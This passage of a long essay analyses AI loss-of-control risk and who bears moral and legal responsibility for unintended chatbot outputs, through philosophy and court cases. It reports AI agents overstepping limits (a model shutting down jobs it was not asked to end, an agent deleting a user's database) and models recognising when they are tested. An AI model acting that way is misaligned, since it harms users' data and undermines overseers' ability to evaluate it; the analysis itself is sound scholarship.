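The review appeared in October 2026, more than a year after the newest models it covers, and its verdict on situational awareness is the most out of date. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues had reported that leading models had begun to show situational awareness reliably in experiments. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, note that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. A model may only be recognising familiar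 kinds of question, as Uuk and colleagues suspect of some earlier models, but good behaviour in a test is still weaker evidence if the model can tell it is being tested.

Bengio and colleagues' assessment is also no longer current. They judged that agents at the time could not operate independently for long, which a loss of control would probably require. But they also reported that the length of tasks agents can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, it would have grown to about 2.7 times its February 2026 level by December 2026.

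Verma and Tkeshelashvili also report that Anthropic called Mythos Preview both its best-aligned model so far and the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. To explain this apparent paradox, the company compared the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because people hire the expert for harder climbs. Verma and Tkeshelashvili dislike the comparison because it treats software as a person whom clients choose to trust. They would rather compare AI to the engine of an aircraft full of passengers.

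If a new model fails a tenth as often as the old one, but its users give it access that makes each failure a hundred times as damaging, the expected harm rises tenfold. In one test, someone asked an early version of Mythos Preview to end a single job, and it also shut down others. Verma and Tkeshelashvili take this as a sign that control can fail even when there is no strong evidence that the model has a hidden goal. Most of the severe incidents involved such early versions, and Anthropic described the final model as greatly improved. The model's most worrying behaviour appeared only after Anthropic's own staff had begun using it, so Verma and Tkeshelashvili want developers to rely less on tests before release and more on gradual deployment and constant monitoring.

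## Who is morally responsible for an output nobody intended

Nobody at Replit wanted its agent to delete Jason Lemkin's database, but somebody still had to take responsibility for the loss. "Responsibility" can mean several things. Causal responsibility is about what contributed to the deletion: the agent's command, Replit's decision to let agents work on live data, and Lemkin's decision to use one. Moral responsibility is about who deserves blame, or at least owes the people affected an explanation. Legal responsibility is about whom a court can punish or order to pay.

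A person can have one kind of responsibility without the others. A lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck has caused the death, but few people would blame him. A shop owner may have to pay for an assistant's mistake without having done anything wrong. So a court can order a chatbot's developer to pay compensation without finding that the developer behaved badly.

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blame, control and knowledge, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). In its example, John presses a button on a wall, which starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. John would lack control if somebody had pushed him against the button, and knowledge if he thought it was a light switch. Either would normally excuse him, unless he should have known better.

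A false sentence from a chatbot seems to meet neither condition. The developer didn't choose the sentence and couldn't have known that the model would write it.

### Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that machines which learn would cause harms for which nobody could fairly take the blame. His argument has five premises:

1. It is just to hold people responsible only for what they control. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives.
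2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator answers for it when it works as described, and the manufacturer answers when it doesn't. People who burn down their house with a candle have themselves to blame, but if the candle explodes, the blame falls on its maker.
3. The maker of a learning machine can't predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
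4. The operator often can't either, because the machine has more information than the operator or works too fast for anyone to supervise.
5. Society won't give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.

Matthias concludes that there is a growing class of harms for which nobody had enough control to be responsible. In one of his examples, a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lift had changed its own settings since the sale. Vallor and Vierkant (2024) point out in *Find the Gap* that the machine can't take the blame either, because it has no moral awareness or judgement.

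Matthias's argument fits the lift better than it fits a chatbot. He was most concerned about machines that keep learning while in use. A test of such a machine today may reveal little about how it will behave next month. A chatbot's weights normally stay the same between updates, so its developer can ask it 10,000 questions before release and expect a similar error rate afterwards, as long as customers ask similar questions.

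*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) extends Matthias's argument to language models on other grounds. It argues that nobody can explain why a model produced a particular token, and that because so many teams, companies and users shape the answer, each can point to the others or to the system's complexity. This describes well how people avoid blame, but they may still deserve it.

The third premise has a more general weakness. Makers who can't predict any particular failure may still know how often failures occur. Matthias rejects this objection in a footnote. Even if 97% of lifts work within 1% of their best performance, he writes, that is no guarantee against errors and so "not a useful answer to the responsibility question". But people often blame each other for taking risks. They would blame someone who fired a rifle into the air above a crowded square, even though the shooter didn't know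 whom the bullet would hit, or whether it would hit anyone.

Philosophers disagree about how specific a person's foresight must be for them to be responsible for a harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some require a belief that the kind of harm that occurred might follow, while others require only a belief that somebody might get hurt. A developer that has measured how often its model gives wrong doses of medicine meets even the stricter requirement.

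### Tracing an output to an earlier choice

Drunk drivers may be unable to control their cars at the moment of a crash, but people still blame them because they chose to drink when they knew they would be driving. Philosophers call this tracing. By the same reasoning, a company may be morally responsible for an AI output it couldn't control if it chose to release a system it knew would err. Vallor and Vierkant call this the most obvious reply to Matthias: the system was "predictably unpredictable", and somebody could have decided not to use it for the task.

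The usual objection to refusing all unpredictable systems is that some do much more good than harm. Releasing an imperfect chatbot may be more like selling a vaccine that causes a severe reaction in one person in a million than like driving drunk, which is wrong even if everyone gets home safely. The manufacturer knows that the vaccine will harm somebody, but does nothing wrong if the vaccine saves many more people, no safer one exists and doctors know the risk.

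Matthias has a similar example, a program that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas without an experienced pathologist. Its programmers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which made false alarms more common. He thinks it would be unjust to blame them for a false alarm if everyone clearly knew the program's limits beforehand. He also allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling its lifts without a proper warning. Tracing responsibility therefore means judging the decision to release a product instead of its output, and that decision may have been justified.

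Even then, somebody may owe an explanation. Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that people are morally answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they were not at fault. The parents of the child the lorry driver killed may ask him what happened and whether he took care, and it would be callous of him to reply that the accident had nothing to do with him. On this view, the people who build, test, sell and use an AI system may all have to answer for the same accident. Kiener calls this an abundance of responsibility, in contrast to the gap Matthias describes.

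Kiener acknowledges that most philosophers don't count answerability without fault as moral responsibility. His account explains why victims can demand explanations and apologies, but it doesn't identify anyone they can blame.

### Meaningful human control

In debates about autonomous weapons, many governments and researchers have demanded "meaningful human control" without defining it precisely. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposed two necessary conditions for such control.

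The first, tracking, requires a system to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that matter to those reasons. They illustrate it with a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs by looking for snow in the background, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, a chatbot that always gave the adult dose of a medicine would be right for most customers but wouldn't be tracking the patient's age.

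Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require tracking only up to a reasonable threshold, which depends on the system's purpose and is higher for a robot in healthcare than for one in a shop. Engineers can also change a system's surroundings, for example by giving self-driving cars their own lanes. A company could likewise have its chatbot pass all questions about drug doses to a pharmacist.

The second condition, called tracing, is stricter than the ordinary idea of tracing. It requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. People who settle an important matter by tossing a coin can't blame the coin, because they knew they were relying on chance. The comparison suits a chatbot well because its software draws tokens at random.

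Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that responsibility gaps can occur. In their example, a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training. No one understands both the weapon's limits and their own responsibility for it. Training and a clear division of duties can close such a gap, so the people who run the organisation may deserve blame for leaving it open. Matthias instead attributes the gap to the technology itself.

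### Tigard's denial that there is a gap

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the idea of a responsibility gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises part of his case as a dilemma. If people can trace a harm to somebody, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If they can't, and a machine isn't a fitting target for blame, then nobody is responsible and the demand for a culprit is misguided, so there is still no gap.

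Tigard also thinks that responsibility is flexible enough to cover new technologies. Vallor and Vierkant mention his comparison with dogs that bite, which are unpredictable and can't be blamed, but which people already hold each other accountable for. In *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, he adds that people adjust how they respond when the target can't understand them. Scolding a chatbot is pointless, but a customer can report its answer and demand that the company improve it.

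Anyone who accepts the second half of the dilemma comes close to conceding Matthias's point. A careless pharmacist who gives the wrong dose deserves blame. If a chatbot replaces the pharmacist and the same mistake is nobody's fault, the victim has lost something, even if blaming anyone who remains would be unfair.

Vallor and Vierkant agree with Tigard that gaps in knowledge and control aren't unique to AI, since people often don't know the real reasons for their own actions. But they object that holding someone responsible works because people are vulnerable to each other's reproaches. A pharmacist who has to face an angry parent may feel ashamed and become more careful. A model can't respond this way, and its developers rarely have to face the people it harms.

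### A wrong dose of medicine

An invented case makes these views easier to compare. A pharmacy chain offers a chatbot that runs on another company's model. A father asks the chatbot how much of a liquid painkiller to give his four-year-old daughter. The answer has the decimal point in the wrong place, so the dose is ten times too high. He gives it to her, and she becomes seriously ill but recovers.

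Before the release, the developer had found this error in 3 of every 1,000 answers about children's doses. It told the chain about the problem and supplied a filter that catches 90% of these errors. The chain switched off the filter because it also blocked many correct answers. The chatbot warned the father to check the dose against the package leaflet, but he didn't.

If customers ask 20,000 such questions a year, the chain can expect about 60 tenfold errors without the filter and 6 with it. Both companies could have known that some parents would get one of these errors, even though nobody could have predicted that this father would.

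The chain seems most to blame, because it removed a protection that worked without being forced to. The developer disclosed the error and offered a remedy, but let a pharmacy switch it off. The father skipped an easy check, though he had some reason to trust a pharmacy. Matthias's reasoning would probably excuse the developer, since it had made the model's limits known, but is much less likely to excuse the chain, which controlled the filter.

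Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would also ask who at the chain decided to switch off the filter. Perhaps the manager who did so had never seen the error rate, while the developer's engineers assumed that no pharmacy would switch it off. That would resemble their example of the programmers and the commanders. But they also discuss pilots, who should check that a cockpit will let them do their duty, or have somebody else check. The manager should likewise have asked what the filter was for, so not knowing is a poor excuse.

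The parties' shares of responsibility needn't add up to 100%. Kiener quotes the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who wrote that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie". If two people each do something wrong, they aren't each half as guilty because there are two of them. *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering* (2026) similarly holds that sharing responsibility among developers, institutions and users doesn't dilute it, and that they needn't bear it equally.

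The table changes one fact of the story at a time. The verdicts are judgements, and a reader might reasonably dispute some of them.

| Changed fact | Developer | Pharmacy chain | Father |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer kept its test results secret. | Much more blame. It withheld a fact that the chain needed. | Less. It didn't know how much risk it was adding. | No change |
| No reasonable test would have revealed the error. | Almost none | Less, but it still removed a safeguard without knowing what might get through. | No change. The warning still told him to check. |
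| The filter was on but missed this error. | No change, or slightly more if the filter could have been better | Much less, though it must still defend answering such questions at all. | No change |
| An update by the developer switched off the filter without notice. | Much more | Little, unless it should have noticed. | No change |
| The same warning appeared under every answer, even about opening hours. | No change | More. It taught customers to ignore the warning. | Less |
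| The chatbot refused at first, and the father got the dose by posing as a doctor. | Less | Less | Much more |

A real case supports the verdict on the overused warning. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer, gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation, which contributed to three deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) reports that one operator had got used to the machine's many cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patients' safety, and tended to ignore them. She didn't notice when the machine was set to give an overdose. Investigators found it hard to blame any single person because several faults had combined, including software errors, poor testing and exaggerated claims of reliability.

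Luck may also matter. If the girl had spat out the medicine, nobody would be responsible for an injury, even though both companies and the father would have behaved just as they did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility*, Zimmerman holds that consequences add nothing to a person's blameworthiness. On his view, the chain is equally to blame for switching off the filter whether or not a child falls ill.

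Changing several facts at once can produce something close to Matthias's gap. Suppose that no reasonable test would have revealed the error, the filter was on, and the father checked a leaflet that contained a misprint. Then neither the companies nor the father was careless. Nobody is to blame for the chatbot's error, though somebody else may be to blame for the misprint. Matthias notes that when an accident is nobody's fault, society normally shares the cost, for example through insurance. Kiener would still expect both companies to explain themselves to the family.

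### An excuse that weakens the defence

Both companies might say that the answer was beyond their control. This partly excuses the answer itself, because nobody chose to misplace the decimal point. But the less control a company has over the doses its chatbot gives, the harder it is to justify releasing it to parents. If the chain says instead that it had its chatbot well under control, the release looks more prudent, but the chain has to explain why it didn't prevent the error.

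According to Senator Blackburn, Google explained Gemma's false stories by saying that all language models make such mistakes. This explanation makes the stories look less like a special fault of Gemma, but it also implies that Google could have expected them.

A company can avoid contradicting itself by making its two claims about different things. The chain could say that it couldn't control any single answer but did control the error rate, and that it considered the rate acceptable. This position requires the chain to have measured the rate and decided what to do about it. The argument is then about whether 60 tenfold errors a year are acceptable when the filter would have reduced them to 6, and most parents would say they aren't.

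The defence also depends on the alternatives. Matthias thought that society couldn't do without learning machines because simpler ones couldn't do their work, but a printed leaflet can state a child's dose. The chain could reply that parents misread leaflets too, which would be a good argument if the chain had compared the two and found that the chatbot caused fewer overdoses.

### Whether monitoring increases blame

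If blame requires knowledge, a company that monitors its chatbot seems to take on responsibility that a competitor avoids by monitoring less. The developer's own test is the best evidence that it knew about the wrong doses, so a cynical manager might conclude that it is safer not to count them.

The manager is partly right, because ignoring a known error is usually worse than not knowing about it. Suppose the chain learns of the girl's overdose on 1 March and could switch the filter back on that day, but waits until 31 March. At a rate of 60 a year, about five more tenfold errors will occur by then, and the filter would have caught four or five of them. The chain is more to blame for these than if it had never heard of the problem.

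But monitoring also adds control, because a company can't correct an error it hasn't noticed. If the chain restores the filter at once, it prevents most of the later overdoses and is much less to blame. Monitoring increases blame only if the company doesn't act on what it finds.

Ignorance does not always excuse people, either. The philosopher Holly Smith uses the term "benighting act" for an act or omission that leaves someone unaware that their later conduct is wrong. John might have thrown away the gym's instruction booklet unread, or ignored a sign saying that the button starts the treadmill. A pharmacy chain that deleted customers' complaints without reading them would be doing much the same. Inadequate follow-up of accident reports contributed to the Therac-25 overdoses.

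Philosophers disagree about when such ignorance is blameworthy. Zimmerman and others think it is blameworthy only if it results from something the person did earlier, knowing it was wrong. On this view, a founder who sincerely never thought of testing a chatbot's doses might be blameless. William FitzPatrick thinks that laziness, arrogance or a lack of curiosity can be enough, if the person could reasonably have been expected to do better. Others require only that the person was aware of taking a risk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of the strictest views object that people could then escape blame by not thinking about whether their actions were wrong.

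For large developers, this disagreement makes little difference. They say publicly that their models invent facts, so a developer that decides not to test a medical chatbot knows roughly what it might miss. That is a knowing choice even by Zimmerman's standard, if the developer also realises that skipping the tests is wrong. A small pharmacy that trusted its supplier might have a better excuse, especially if the supplier had exaggerated how reliable the model was.

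A company is less to blame for failing to monitor its chatbot if it had a good reason, such as the privacy rules that slowed Anthropic's search for its server faults. A company that misses an error because it protects its customers' medical questions is less to blame than one that misses the same error because it wanted to save money. But privacy only justifies not reading real conversations, and the chain could still have its staff test the chatbot with made-up questions about children's doses.

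## How courts and liability rules treat unintended outputs

A court hearing the family's claim over the wrong dose would have to decide whether anyone must pay compensation or stop doing something, but not exactly how much blame each party deserved. The outcome would depend on the kind of claim. Some claims fail unless the company was careless, while others can succeed even if it took every precaution. Arguing that it couldn't control what the chatbot wrote may help the company against a claim that requires carelessness, but is a weak defense against other claims.

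### Air Canada's chatbot

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that passengers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The reply linked to a page that ruled out claims after the trip. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars to fly to Toronto and back and applied for a partial refund, which Air Canada refused.

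In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated a small claim as a case of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt therefore had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care and negligently made a misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", though people often attribute those words to the airline. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission and found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot.

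The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It relied mainly on the contradiction between two parts of the airline's website, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part against the other. It didn't say what testing would have been enough, and Air Canada's ability to control the chatbot's sentences played almost no part in the decision. The airline gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so the tribunal never learned whether it ran on a language model. The conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the chatbot may have followed a script.

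Moffatt won $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning fits Sam's email well. Anysphere could hardly have argued that customers should distrust its own support service about its subscriptions. A customer who sued would still have needed to show a loss.

English law has the same starting point. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is a group of lawyers and judges that explains how existing law applies to new technology. In a non-binding 2026 legal statement on liability for AI harms, it took the view that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales, so people can bring claims only against the people and companies behind it.

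An employer usually has to pay for harm that an employee wrongfully causes at work, even if the employer was careful. This rule requires a wrong by a person, so it doesn't cover chatbots. If a shop replaces a careless clerk with a chatbot that makes the same mistake, the customer may have to prove that the shop itself was careless or broke a contract, which can be harder.

### OpenAI and the invented embezzlement

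The journalist Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. The summary falsely said that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling the foundation's money. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), Riehl found out within an hour and a half that this was untrue. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia, and the court ruled for the company in May 2025 without a trial.

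The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken ChatGPT's summary as fact without checking, according to the order quoted in law professor Eric Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. Riehl knew that ChatGPT sometimes invented things, had seen OpenAI's repeated warnings, and didn't believe the summary.

Walters also argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a chatbot that it knew would make false statements. This argument resembles how philosophers trace a harm back to an earlier choice. The court replied that OpenAI would then be liable for any mistaken output "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk of errors", which would be strict liability rather than negligence. Walters had presented no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently.

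The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that a person is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm that it would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. In the pharmacy example, the filter would prevent about 54 tenfold errors a year. If each caused $2,000 of harm on average, the filter would prevent $108,000 of harm. If it also sent 5,000 harmless questions to a pharmacist at $4 each, it would cost $20,000, so switching it off would be negligent by this test. Courts rarely have such neat figures, but Walters offered neither side of the comparison. He named no precaution that OpenAI had wrongly left out, and he conceded that he had suffered no actual damages.

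As a public figure, Walters also had to show "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The court thought that OpenAI's efforts to reduce hallucination ruled this out. OpenAI's expert had called those efforts "industry-leading", and Walters presented no expert who disagreed.

In Walters's case, OpenAI's efforts to control errors mattered more than whether it could prevent them. OpenAI didn't have to show that it could have prevented the false sentence, and its attempts to make such sentences rarer helped it win. The think tank AEI (2025) approved of the decision because it encourages developers to warn users and reduce errors. Eric Goldman saw a weakness in it, because a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard that courts then use to judge it.

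Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) reports that, before the ruling, Walters compared OpenAI to a gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not, but…". The comparison would carry more weight in a stronger case. If an employer had believed a similar summary about a private citizen and refused to hire them, the warnings would have done little to protect that person. The Georgia court didn't have to decide such a case, because the only person shown to have read the story didn't believe it.

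### Orders against xAI and Google in Germany

On 6 August 2025 Grok's account on X posted a list of German organisations that supposedly depended on state money. The list included the campaign group Campact, which denies receiving any. Hamburg's regional court ordered xAI not to repeat the claim about Campact, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach (LG Hamburg, 2025).

The court held that it didn't matter that an AI had written the post. Readers might even give the claim more weight, because Grok describes its statements as based on facts. xAI ran the account and had made Grok's statements its own by presenting them there. The company had a chance to respond but submitted nothing about Campact's funding, so the court treated the claim as untrue. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* classifies the order as a preliminary injunction. The court issued it quickly and without a hearing, so it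 didn't test what xAI might have said about how little it can control Grok's answers.

That argument might not have helped. Under the German rules Campact relied on, a person can demand an end to false and damaging statements even if nobody was at fault. The claim depends on who is answerable for the statement and whether it might appear again. The post was still online when the court decided, although xAI could easily have taken it down.

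LG München I (2026), a judgment by a regional court in Munich, examines a company's control much more closely. When people typed the name of a local publisher's online shop into Google, the search engine suggested adding the German word for "scam". An AI overview above the search results then confirmed the suspicion and linked the publisher to companies that had nothing to do with it. The first source it listed was a law firm's article that didn't mention the publisher.

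Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information automatically. German courts have long protected ordinary search engines on this ground, and normally require them to act only after someone has reported an obvious violation. The Munich court refused to extend this protection to the overview because it contained claims that none of the linked pages made, and only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms. Google could also have checked the overview against its source pages, whereas an ordinary search engine has no practical way to check whether a stranger's website is accurate. The court added that people do not need AI overviews to use the internet.

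The court was willing to consider that Google's duty to check might begin only after a complaint. But the publisher's lawyers had complained on 2 February 2026, and a similar overview still appeared on 10 February. Google asked for more information on 24 February. The text later changed, which Google attributed to machine learning, but the court still issued the order.

Google also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court answered that the chance to check a false statement doesn't excuse whoever makes it, and that an overview would be much less useful if people had to read every source. The Georgia court had given much more weight to users' knowledge that chatbots make mistakes, but in its case the reader had checked the chatbot's statement.

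In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno argues that the Munich ruling "draws the line at control" and that several German courts are moving in the same direction. But on 1 June, four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court hearing a trademark and unfair competition dispute declined to treat AI summaries as the search company's own commercial statements, according to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). The court reasoned that the company only provides the technical framework and that users understand the summaries to be based on other websites.

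The two decisions are compatible, since they concern different laws and the Munich one is only an interim order. But the courts disagree about what matters, with the Munich court looking at what Google could influence and check, and the Berlin court at where the information came from. The Munich court's argument works best for systems that link to sources. A chatbot that answers from its weights alone has no linked pages to compare with its answer, though a support bot's owner can compare its answers with the company's own rules.

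### The Hangzhou ruling

On 29 June 2025 a Chinese user asked a chatbot about applying to a university, and its answer included a campus that didn't exist. When he objected, the chatbot insisted that the campus was real and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After he showed it information from the university's website, it admitted the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there, demanding 9,999 yuan from the company that developed and ran the chatbot.

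The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, dates the ruling to December 2025, although other accounts place it in January 2026. It adds that the full judgment was not public when the paper was written, so what follows depends on published summaries.

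The chatbot's promise of 100,000 yuan didn't bind the company. An AI isn't a legal person, so it can't make promises of its own or act as a company's agent. The company had not used the chatbot to announce an offer, and the court thought nobody could reasonably rely on such a randomly generated promise.

The more important question was whether the user had to prove fault. The court said yes. Song and Wu, who cover the case in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026) (roughly, "China's first lawsuit over harm from a generative AI's hallucination"), list four reasons:

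- The chatbot is a service with no single specific purpose, so nobody can inspect its quality as they would inspect a product.
- The information it generates isn't normally highly dangerous.
- The company can't sufficiently foresee and control what the chatbot generates.
- Liability without fault might place too heavy a burden on the company and hold back the industry.

The company's lack of control helped it in the Hangzhou case but wasn't enough by itself to win. The court still examined three duties. A provider must strictly prevent illegal content. It must prominently warn users that answers may be wrong, with a more immediate warning where important interests are at stake. It must also use the industry's usual measures to improve accuracy, such as retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's input.

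Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explains in a comment printed with the article that a provider that generates illegal content has broken its duty whatever precautions it took, while the duty about accuracy concerns only the effort it makes. The court found that the company had met its duties with its warnings and its use of retrieval. It also found no proof that the user had lost anything or that the false campus had influenced his application.

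According to CTILS, the court expected more of chatbots in fields such as healthcare and psychological counselling. Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG concludes from this and other Chinese cases that "control and commercial benefit will result in higher expected duty". A company that can easily filter a particular kind of answer therefore has less excuse for not doing so.

### Why the cases came out differently

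| Case | What the claimant wanted | Did control over outputs matter? | Effect of warnings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moffatt v. Air Canada | Money | Hardly. Air Canada answered for its whole website. | Air Canada couldn't rely on the correct page it had linked to. | Moffatt won. |
| Walters v. OpenAI | Money | Yes, as effort. OpenAI had tried to reduce errors. | They helped OpenAI. | OpenAI won. |
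| LG Hamburg | An end to a false claim | The court didn't discuss it. xAI answered for its account. | The court didn't discuss them. | xAI has to stop. |
| LG München I | An end to several false claims | Yes. Google could influence and check the overview. | Users' general caution didn't help Google. | Google has to stop, except for some of the claims. |
| Hangzhou Internet Court | Money | Yes. Limited control was a reason to require fault. | They helped the company. | The company won. |

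Much of the difference comes from what the claimants asked for. Campact and the Munich publisher asked the courts to stop false statements, so fault didn't matter. Moffatt, Walters and the Chinese user sought damages under rules that required proof of carelessness. Of these three, only Moffatt had clearly believed a false answer and lost money because of it.

Air Canada's chatbot in Moffatt had also made a plausible statement, about the airline's fares, which an airline can check against a short list of rules. A general chatbot may have to answer questions about any university, lawsuit or medicine, and the Hangzhou court thought that checking all its answers was beyond current technology. How easily the answers can be checked matters more than whether the defendant deployed or developed the chatbot. If OpenAI's own support bot invented a refund rule for ChatGPT subscribers, OpenAI would be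 in much the same position as Air Canada.

The evidence also affected the outcomes. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about its chatbot and didn't supply the contract terms it wanted to rely on. OpenAI presented expert evidence, which Walters didn't rebut. Both results might have been closer if Air Canada had prepared its case as OpenAI did, and OpenAI had prepared as little as Air Canada.

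### Control over updates under the EU directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products replaces rules from 1985. It covers software, including AI systems, and makes manufacturers pay for damage from a defective product even if they were not at fault. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect.

Under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for harm the product causes. That description comes close to fitting a chatbot. The Hangzhou court, which was mostly concerned with what a company could reasonably have prevented, treated unpredictability as a reason against strict liability. The directive instead addresses who should pay for harm that nobody prevented, and it assigns that risk to the manufacturer.

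Even with the pharmacy's filter on, about six tenfold errors a year would get through. If a court accepted the filter as reasonable care, the victims of those errors would probably get nothing for negligence. Under the directive, they could still claim if they showed that the chatbot was defective and had injured them.

The directive also has its own definition of "manufacturer's control". A product is within that control if the manufacturer

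- adds or changes a component, updates or modifies the product, or authorises or consents to someone else's doing so; or
- is able to supply software updates or upgrades, either itself or through someone else.

A product is within the manufacturer's control under this definition if the manufacturer can supply updates to it. The manufacturer doesn't have to be able to predict what the product will do, so control in this sense is much closer to the ability to modify a system than to the ability to direct it. ChatGPT would have been within OpenAI's control by this test throughout the months when its models kept mentioning goblins.

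Under a long-standing defence, a manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when the product first went on the market. This is fair to a kettle maker, who can't do anything about the kettle after selling it. According to *EU Product Liability Directive 101*, however, a developer can't use the defence if the later defect came from software within its control, including updates or the lack of them. The defence would therefore fail if a medical chatbot gave correct doses in January and the developer's update in March made some of them ten times too high. The directive's preamble applies the same principle to machine-learning algorithms, so the maker of Matthias's learning lift could not escape liability simply by saying that the lift had changed its own settings since the sale.

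A missing update counts against the manufacturer only if the product needed it to stay safe. The directive doesn't require anyone to supply updates, and a manufacturer isn't liable for the lack of a safety update if the owner failed to install the one it supplied. This exception hardly matters for a chatbot in a data centre, because the company installs the updates itself. It matters more for a model like Gemma, because Google can't update copies on other people's machines. The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software outside any commercial activity.

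Control over updates also weakens a second defence, which applies when nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available. The manufacturer has to show that this was true for the whole time it controlled the product. Developers control a chatbot for as long as they can update it, so researchers may expose the defect during that time. The company's own knowledge is irrelevant, so a developer that refuses to test its model can't rely on this defence if other people's tests could have revealed the defect.

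### Which errors the directive covers

Most of the errors in the court cases fall outside the directive. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that people don't use for professional purposes. It doesn't cover pure financial loss, such as Moffatt's fare, or damage to reputation, such as Walters's. Jason Lemkin's deleted database contained business data, so the directive wouldn't help him either. The executive who missed a meeting while waiting for Matthias's lift couldn't claim for that under the directive.

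The girl's overdose was a physical injury, but her family might face another problem because the preamble states that information isn't a product, and a dose in a chatbot's answer looks a lot like information. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice decided that a newspaper containing dangerous advice wasn't a defective product. A column in the newspaper had recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader was injured.

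The pharmacy chain could compare its chatbot to that newspaper. The family could reply that the software itself malfunctioned, since the chatbot produced the wrong dose while running, whereas a newspaper prints what a person wrote. The directive expressly recognises that software can cause damage "through its execution". The family's argument seems stronger for a chatbot designed to give medical advice than for one that quotes a leaflet with a misprint, but the directive's wording could support either side.

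If the family won this point, the other rules would mostly favour them. The chain would count as a manufacturer if it offered the chatbot under its own name, and the developer could be liable for a defective component. The family could claim the full amount from either. A warning to check the leaflet would be one factor in judging the chatbot's safety, but couldn't make a defective product safe. The father's failure to check might not reduce the compensation, because the preamble mentions reductions for the injured person's negligence, and the injured person was his daughter.

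The directive applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. Member states must put it into national law by the same date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. A directive doesn't by itself impose duties on private companies, so a victim in a country that misses the deadline can't simply sue a chatbot developer under it.

Chatbots already on the market stay under the old rules until someone substantially modifies them. Where product-safety law sets no other threshold, a substantial modification is a change in a product's performance, purpose or type that the original risk assessment didn't foresee and that creates or increases a hazard. Putting a new model in an existing chatbot might qualify. Adding a few lines to the system prompt probably wouldn't, unless they turned a travel assistant into a medical adviser, for example.

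### Blocking a falsehood and correcting it

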